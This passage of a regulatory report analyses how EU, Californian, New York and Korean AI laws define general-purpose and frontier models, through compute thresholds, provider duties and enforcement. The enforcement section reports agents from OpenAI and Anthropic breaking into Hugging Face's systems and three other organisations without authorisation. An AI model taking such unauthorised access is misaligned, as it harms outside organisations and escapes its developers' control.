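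All these results depend on the word "only". In its earlier questions and answers, the European Commission wrote that a model could be general even if someone had developed, fine-tuned or otherwise modified it "to be particularly good at a specific task". This is compatible with the later examples. A transcription model trained from scratch has never learned to do anything else, but a chat model fine-tuned to write legal contracts can probably still translate a letter, summarise an article and write a poem, so its specialisation doesn't exclude it.

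The difficult cases lie between these two. Heavy fine-tuning can weaken a model's other abilities without eliminating them, and the company that did the fine-tuning may never have measured what is left. Neither document gives a method for measuring it.

### How vague is "significant generality"?

One objection to the phrase "significant generality" is that nobody can count tasks without first deciding what one task is. Translation among 50 languages could be one task or more than a thousand, and classifying emails as spam, urgent or personal could be one task or three. The Act also sets no level of performance that counts as competent.

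The European Commission accepts part of this objection. It acknowledges that Article 3(63) lists general factors without specific criteria, but considers a precise list of tasks unfeasible because general-purpose models have so many uses. It argues that the conditions need to be simple to check because many companies have to assess their models. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", promises to look for other criteria that small companies could use, and may take benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into account in future.

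This is a reasonable answer for the developer of a chatbot, who now only needs to estimate compute. It is little help to the developer of a specialised model, because every exception depends on the undefined phrase.

The guidelines are not binding on providers either. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading. The Commission has promised to revise the guidelines when practical experience, court rulings or changes in technology require it. No revision seems to have appeared as of May 2026, when the Commission's page for the guidelines still had the original date of 18 July 2025. The 2026 dates in some law firms' summaries appear to be when the firms updated their web pages.

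### Foundation models in California and in the ISO/IEC draft

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The wording is very close to the European Parliament's 2023 definition. Meeting this definition creates no duties by itself, because the law regulates developers of frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

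| | Training data | Generality | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford report | broad | no separate condition | people can adapt it to many |
| SB 53 | broad | designed for general output | people can adapt it to many |
| AI Act | no condition | displays significant generality | can competently perform many |

The definitions differ most in the last column. The first two require only that people can adapt the model to other uses, whereas the AI Act requires the model itself to be capable of the tasks. BERT can fill in missing words and produce vectors, but a developer must fine-tune it for most practical tasks. It is therefore clearly a foundation model in the Stanford sense, but it is doubtful whether it is a general-purpose model in the EU sense, even apart from the Commission's test.

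"Generality of output" can mean that a model produces many kinds of content or that people can use its output for many purposes. An embedding model does not qualify under the first reading, because it always returns a vector, but it might under the second. The word "designed" suggests that some derived models fall outside the definition. A firm that turns a chat model into a CV classifier has designed it for one specific output, even if the weights retain much general knowledge.

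The ISO/IEC draft amendment is clearer on this point. It notes that a foundation model need not be used for generative AI, so an encoder could qualify however "output" is interpreted.

### What providers must do

In the EU, the duties apply to the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Some of them do not apply if the provider releases the model as open source.

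| Duty | Does it apply to open-source models? |
|---|---|
| keep technical documentation for the AI Office | no |
| give documentation to companies that build the model into their systems | no |
| appoint a representative in the EU (for providers based elsewhere) | no |
| adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | yes |
| publish a summary of the training content | yes |

The documentation for the AI Office covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. A provider that never measured energy consumption can estimate it from the computing resources. The European Commission expects the documentation for downstream companies to cover the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, the tools needed to run it, and where the training data came from. Providers must keep both sets of documentation up to date while the model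 is in use.

The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect the reservations of rightsholders who don't want developers to mine their works. Open-source developers must also have this policy and publish a training summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

To qualify for the open-source exemptions, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission excludes licences limited to research or non-commercial use, and licences that require extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses. The provider can't charge for the model, but it can sell optional support. Offering the model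 only on a website funded by advertising counts as charging for it, and collecting users' personal data in exchange for access usually does too.

The Apache 2.0 licence of Qwen3 should meet these conditions, so Alibaba would only need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. These providers need not retrain a model or make it "unlearn" data where this is impossible, but they must disclose and justify any resulting gaps. The extension may also cover some later releases, because the European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model.

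None of the open-source exemptions apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to be in this class if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft.

Providers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drawn up by independent experts. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and its chapter on safety and security applies to those whose models carry systemic risk. A provider that doesn't sign has to explain its own measures, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. If the Commission fines a signatory, it may reduce the fine in view of the commitments the company has carried out.

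### When a model is on the market

The duties begin when a provider places the model on the EU market. This means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A provider can do this by offering the model through an API, uploading it to a public repository, copying it onto a customer's computers, or putting it inside a chatbot or phone app. If a developer uploads a model to a site that hosts other people's models, the developer, not the site, is the provider.

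A company can become a provider in the EU without dealing with anyone there. For example, a US developer might supply a model to a US customer, who builds it into software and sells the software in France. The European Commission treats the developer as the provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU. If the developer has done so, for instance through a clause in its terms, the customer becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties.

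A company does not become a provider just by using someone else's model. The European Commission gives the example of an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market. The employer does not have to check whether the model complies.

A developer that uses its model only internally may still have placed it on the market if the model is essential to a product or service the developer provides to others, or if the model affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to assess loan applications would probably meet the second condition, even if no customer ever saw the model.

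Recital 97 makes an exception for some internal uses. According to the European Commission, the exception applies only if the company uses the model just for internal processes that are not essential for serving others, the use does not affect anyone's rights, and the model has no systemic risk. Because of the last condition, a model could fail to qualify on account of its advanced capabilities alone.

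This question gained practical importance in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally "had the broadest confirmed role". Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume the Act does not cover such models. The question will matter more as AI companies use unreleased models to help build the next ones.

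The main argument against coverage is that Article 3(63) itself excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. An AI company could argue that its internal research model fits this exclusion exactly. But if the company relies on that model to build the products it sells, the model may be essential for providing them, and the Commission's examples then suggest that it is covered. The exclusion was probably easier to apply when research models were just early versions of products. The Act does not clearly address a research model that is used for valuable work for years but never goes on sale.

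### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not penalise providers for breaking these rules. Its new powers include evaluating models and restricting their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

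The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler infers that the Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from downstream companies.

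Most of the requests concerned copyright. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the news site Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. She said it had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. Borak (2026) reported that the companies were in the US, Europe and Asia.

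These requests come before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A company that ignores one can expect a second request, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, he said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

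The incidents have since become the first real test of the Act's scope. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. One case was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these events. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

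Investigations could take years. Draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Staffing may also slow the work. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

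In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about their own models. They want the EU to be able to verify figures such as compute use. The 10²³ test has the same weakness. Anyone can estimate the training compute of Qwen3-0.6B, because Alibaba has published its parameter and token counts. For a closed model, the AI Office generally has to start from the provider's own estimate.

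## Definitions based on training compute: frontier models and systemic risk

Laws aimed at the most advanced AI models identify them mainly by training compute. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and South Korea use 10²⁶. These thresholds are 100 and 1,000 times the 10²³ FLOP in the European Commission's test for general-purpose models, because legislators wanted to cover only the few companies whose models might cause harm on a very large scale.

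### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

| Law | Training compute | Class | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | over 10²⁵ FLOP | general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | must be a general-purpose model | notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights |
| California SB 53 | over 10²⁶ operations | frontier model | must be a foundation model | publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
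| SB 53, large developers | over 10²⁶ operations | frontier model | annual revenue over $500 million | also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | over 10²⁶ operations | frontier model | must be a foundation model | publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, large developers | over 10²⁶ operations | frontier model | annual revenue over $500 million | California's extra duties, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
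| South Korea's AI Basic Act | at least 10²⁶ FLOP | high-performance AI | state of the art, with potential for widespread and significant impact | manage risks over the whole life of the system, report safety incidents within 24 hours |

The legal effect of crossing the threshold varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, it creates a presumption that the provider can contest, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. California and New York have neither option, so a foundation model is a frontier model if and only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. In South Korea, compute is one of three conditions, all of which a system must meet, as Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

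Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. The revenue test counts the previous calendar year's revenue, including that of affiliates, so a start-up with huge investments but few sales could train a frontier model without being a "large" developer. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 therefore explicitly covers unreleased models, whereas companies can still dispute whether the AI Act does.

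As originally signed in December 2025, New York's law required both 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, and it had a separate clause for models made by distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough, agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

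The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word and drops both the cost condition and the distillation clause. New York remains stricter in some respects. Large developers must file a statement every two years naming their main owners, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers have the same reporting duties but do not face these penalties. The act exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

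South Korea's ministry of science set its training-compute threshold by decree, citing the American 10²⁶ standard as one reason. The threshold is a cumulative total of operations, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says, but some summaries, including Eichen's, give it in operations per second, a measure of computer speed. Developers subject to the threshold must update their risk assessments every quarter, through a team independent of product development. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has promised not to impose fines in the first year.

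When the Korean law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model met the law's conditions, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The compute condition alone does not easily explain this, because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok-3. Either the government did not accept such estimates or it thought that the other two conditions ruled these models out. It revised the decree in July 2026, but the changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern matters like procurement and support for start-ups.

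The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's revoked 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models above that threshold. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. California and New York adopted the higher threshold and the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

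### What counts towards the total

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples of what to include and what to exclude.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model's parameters | evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model |
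| generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| training any existing weights that the provider merges or uses as a starting point | training the teacher model in distillation |
| | training auxiliary models, such as reward models |
| | experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them |
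| | repeating calculations to save memory |

The rule on discarded samples can greatly increase the compute a provider must count. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked the best 10 without generating the rest.

Suppose a company uses a model with 400 billion parameters to write a trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains a model with 8 billion parameters on what remains. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

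2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

Training on the remaining 100 billion tokens takes far less:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

More than 99% of this total comes from generating the synthetic data. The company does not have to count that compute if the data are publicly accessible. The Commission allows this because a developer who collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which parts a model wrote. But the exclusion also seems to let a company lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

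The exclusion for auxiliary models covers only the compute used to train them. For example, Alibaba's guard model supplied the reward for training Qwen3-4B. The compute used to train the guard model would not count towards Qwen3-4B's total, but the compute used to generate Qwen3-4B's answers during that training probably would, under the general rule.

California and New York count compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. Neither state's law mentions synthetic data, so the same model can have a smaller compute total under California law than under EU rules, though the difference will rarely matter while the two thresholds are so far apart.

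### Estimating the total before training ends

Providers can use the 6·P·D formula or work from their hardware. In the hardware method, the total is the number of chips, multiplied by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved on average:

C = N · L · H · U

One of the European Commission's examples uses Nvidia H100 chips running at 50% of their peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips take about 23 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly eight months to reach 10²⁶. All operations count equally regardless of precision, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic does not reduce the total.

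The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in the training compute a provider reports, and the provider should document its assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the upper end of that range is over the 10²⁵ threshold. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the actual compute could be on either side of the threshold.

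A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If this estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the two weeks start then, possibly months before the model exists. A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep monitoring its total compute, including any training it does after release.

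### Contesting the EU classification

When it notifies the European Commission, a provider can argue that its model should not be classed as posing systemic risk. The natural argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The provider has the burden of proof. It should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, its training data and the tools it is expected to use. The case will be harder to make the further the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

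A provider cannot avoid the classification by citing its safety measures. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still has systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing. Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

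The Commission judges whether a model is "high-impact" by comparing it with the most advanced models of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the most advanced models of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that released an equally capable model in late 2026 would have to notify the Commission but could reasonably expect to persuade it that the model is not high-impact. The threshold is therefore less rigid than it appears, but each model requires a separate procedure.

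The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, but no earlier than six months after the designation.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a model of proteins trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper is right that the conditions in Article 51 are alternatives, so ESM3's low compute does not rule this out. But ESM3 must first be a general-purpose AI model, which looks harder to establish because it generates proteins rather than language, images or video. The Commission would need to use its exception for models that fail the usual test but are unusually versatile.

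### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out the main case for using compute as a threshold. Research on scaling laws shows that models generally become more capable as their training compute grows. A developer can estimate compute before training, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud companies can potentially check the compute figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

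Erben and colleagues conclude that other measures do worse on these points. But they recommend using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability over time. They also admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, because the field changes quickly.

So far, outsiders can only partly check a model's training compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes reached 10²⁵ FLOP, but it rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. Many developers publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch infers the compute of some language models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, far more than the 30% error the Commission allows. The AI Office is better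 able to check because it can demand a provider's records.

### Algorithmic progress

Better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute, so models trained with the threshold amount of compute become more capable over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail.

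Epoch's test of its own method shows the effect near the EU threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ from the model's benchmark scores. By the standards of slightly earlier models, it performed like one above the threshold. The gap is within the method's usual error, so this single case is weak evidence. DeepSeek-V2 is a stronger example because it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and its scores suggested 4.6 times as much.

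Algorithmic progress is less of a problem for the narrower purpose that Erben and colleagues have in mind. Companies with the most compute can use the better methods too, so the largest training runs should still tend to produce the most capable models. Compute can therefore still help rank models, even as the capability achievable with 10²⁵ operations changes. It is a much less reliable way to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the compute needed for that ability could fall below any fixed threshold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that compute governance could become ineffective if algorithmic progress continues at its current pace. It also finds that only very tight caps on compute would slow that progress dramatically.

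### Computation at run time

A model can often give better answers if it uses more compute after training, for example by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and choosing among them. None of the thresholds count this compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives a hypothetical example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses enough compute at run time. A reduction of that size would move a model from above every threshold to below all of them.

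*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expresses doubt that the EU's threshold captures the source of reasoning models' ability, unless one reads the phrase "computation used for its training" quite broadly. The counting rules partly address this concern, because the EU, California and New York all count the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach models to reason. They do not count the compute that the finished model uses to answer its users.

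*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes including run-time compute in any measure of a model's performance, and cites a report that companies already use about four times as much compute to run models as to train them. If a legal definition also counted run-time compute, the same weights could meet it when working on a hard research problem but not when drafting an email, because the amount used for an answer depends on the customer and the task. The developer of an open model could not know the total.

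Ansari favors keeping training thresholds as a first filter and adding controls on how people run models, such as monitoring and verification. He finds that 15 of 20 such mechanisms rest on technology that major providers already use commercially. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to evade them. Controls at a cloud provider also do little about models that people run on their own hardware.

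### Distillation

A small model (the student) that learns from a large one (the teacher) can acquire some of its abilities with a fraction of the compute. Because the EU doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, the student may be far below 10²⁵ FLOP even if the teacher was far above it. This weakens the link between compute and capability more directly than algorithmic progress does, because the compute was used but is counted toward another model.

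Counting all of the teacher's compute would create the opposite error. A model with 600 million parameters would be classed as a systemic-risk model if its teacher was, even though a model of that size could inherit only a small part of the teacher's abilities. New York's original law tried to address distilled models separately, but the amendment removed that provision.

### How many models cross each threshold

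Epoch lists 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the latest released in mid-2025, and could not rule out that another 22 also exceed that level. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch calls its Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ speculative. Several other models on the list have no numerical estimate.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be a tenth of the size of the largest run about 18 months later. Both that paper and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast how many models will exceed compute thresholds.

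| Forecast from spring 2025 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, end of 2028 | 103–306 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | no figure | about 30 (10–80 across scenarios) |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | no figure | 235 (61–528 across scenarios) |

Epoch counts only notable models that have been made public, and it treats all the versions from one large training run as one model, so the true totals could be higher. Even by its count, the EU's threshold is already too low for the purpose Erben and colleagues recommend. Several of the 33 models have since been superseded, but the Commission would still have to deal with many more than 20 if each new model above 10²⁵ FLOP went through the full procedure.

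The Commission can raise the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for this to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. France might care because of the French company Mistral AI. Epoch estimates that two Mistral models were trained with 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so both would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶.

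In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed the threshold review among the year's priorities and postponed work on other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were about to exceed it (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Ansari lists 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September. Postponing the other criteria makes the Commission more dependent on a threshold it has not yet updated.

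A moving threshold would avoid repeated revisions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a roughly stable number of models, about 15 a year. But a company's duties would then depend on its competitors. A training run planned for one side of the threshold could end up on the other because of what another company trained in the meantime.

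California's Department of Technology has to weigh the same trade-off. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether the definitions still track the frontier, whether a company can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does or doesn't.

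All these thresholds exclude small models almost automatically. A model with 8 billion parameters would need to train on more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Specialised models built from a frontier model's weights are harder to classify, because the EU counts the compute used to train those weights. Such a model could pass 10²⁵ FLOP as soon as its developer starts adapting it. However, only general-purpose models can enter the systemic-risk class, and a two-label classifier would hardly qualify as one.

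### Regulating the company

One alternative is to regulate companies by their size or their spending on AI research, whatever models they build. This would avoid most of the problems with counting compute. A company could not escape regulation by distilling a large model into a small one or by moving compute from training to run time, and its unreleased models would be covered from the start. Many of the duties, such as protecting model weights and deciding who can approve a release, already concern the company more than any particular model.

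Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on compute with one based on revenue. But under both states' laws, a company's revenue still matters only if it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model.

Dropping the compute condition would risk missing a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. Revenue in particular is a poor measure because a new laboratory can spend billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything. A spending test would fix that problem, but regulators would have to decide which costs count as AI research.

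Whether the rules covered a small specialised model would depend entirely on who made it. An embedding model from Alibaba could be covered because Alibaba is large, while a software firm's CV-screening classifier would not be, even though the classifier is much more likely to affect someone's life. Legislators could reduce this effect by limiting the duties to a company's most capable models, but they would then need a way to identify those models.

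### Testing what models can do

Compute is a proxy for capability, so another option is to test capability directly. Critics of compute thresholds tend to favour approaches like this. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects that thresholds based on a single number depart from the AI Act's original principle of technological neutrality. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF calls the Korean threshold blunt and wants oversight based on performance.

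The AI Act already allows for tests of a model's capabilities. Its legal criterion is high-impact capabilities. Training compute only creates a presumption that a model has them, and the Commission may add benchmarks and other indicators. Researchers have proposed combining the results of many benchmarks into a single score and comparing it with the scores of the leading models.

The main objection is that a developer learns its model's scores after paying for the training, and a risk such as weight theft can arise before any testing. Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. The same model may fail a task when it has to answer immediately but pass when it has an hour and a web browser. A company that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to look for its model's best performance, so the tests would need outside evaluators or strict rules on how to run them. Compute thresholds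 have neither problem, which is a good reason to use them to decide which models to test first.

Capability tests would usually exempt small specialised models, because an embedding model or a classifier cannot attempt most of the questions. However, a test of general ability could miss a narrow model that is dangerous in one field. ESM3 would presumably score badly on law exams and mathematics problems, but those scores would not measure its ability to help someone design proteins.

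Capability is also a poor guide to some kinds of harm. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. A modest bias in a model with a hundred million users may do more damage than a severe one in a model that hardly anyone uses. A test based on reach alone could cover a popular small model that any compute threshold would miss, although under the AI Act the model would still have to be general-purpose.

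### Listing dangerous traits

Legislators could also regulate AI systems based on specific traits that worry them instead of general measures of ability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which was introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 but has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) suggests a single trait, how autonomously an AI agent operates.

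SB 53 includes such a list in its definition of catastrophic risk: giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the developer or user. California uses the list to decide which risks a frontier developer must manage, whereas a trait-based law would use a similar list to decide which models to regulate or ban.

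This approach ties the rule closely to the harm, and neither algorithmic progress nor distillation would undermine it. But dangerous traits are often ordinary abilities in a different setting. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help a company repair its software or help a criminal break in. A broad list of dangerous traits may therefore cover products that millions of people already use. If the list is narrow, developers can dispute whether a model has the trait, and a ban makes the consequences of losing that dispute very serious.

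Small specialised models would gain the least certainty from such a list. A trait like autonomous operation would exclude embedding models and classifiers, which take no actions of their own, even when an autonomous agent relies on them. But a carelessly worded trait about knowledge of dangerous subjects could cover a guard model as well as the models it is supposed to make safer, because a guard model has to recognise questions about nerve agents in order to block them.

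## When a modified model counts as a new model

In EU law, whether a changed model is a new model depends first on who changed it. If the original provider changed it, it is still the same model, however much fine-tuning was done. If another company changed it, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The main sign of a significant change is that it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Both rules come from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines and are not in the AI Act itself.

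### Changes by the original provider

The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities from a large amount of data. Anything the provider later does to the model before or after release, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of that lifecycle. A base model, the chat model made from it and a later, improved chat model are therefore one model if they come from the same pre-training run.

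The European Commission chose this broad notion of a model because developers rarely work in clearly separate stages. They merge saved versions of the weights, distil models, and quantise them (store the weights at lower precision to save memory). It would be hard to decide after each step whether the result was a new model.

The lifecycle rule lets a provider update one set of technical documentation instead of writing a new set for every release. But it also makes some duties last longer. The provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce the risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

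The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) proposed a stricter rule, under which a provider's own changes would have produced a distinct model if they used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final compute threshold applies only to changes made by other companies.

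A provider can now change its model drastically without creating a new one. The main limit is that another large pre-training run would presumably start a new lifecycle, but the Commission gives no minimum size for such a run. If Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on another 36 trillion tokens of general text, it would be unclear whether the company had continued the old model or pre-trained a new one.

### Changes by another company

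The AI Act does not clearly state when a company that changes someone else's model takes on duties for it. Recital 97 mentions that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", and recital 109 limits the resulting duties to the modification. But Article 25, which sets out how other companies can take over a provider's duties, covers only high-risk AI systems.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, reject the possibility that only the original provider ever has duties, because that provider often knows nothing about the fine-tuning. Under that rule, a company could also fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech, and nobody would have to assess the result. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that a company may become a provider by releasing a modified model, but consider it uncertain how much change that takes.

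The European Commission counts a modified model as new only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It draws on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. To make this easier to check, the Commission adds an "indicative criterion" of whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

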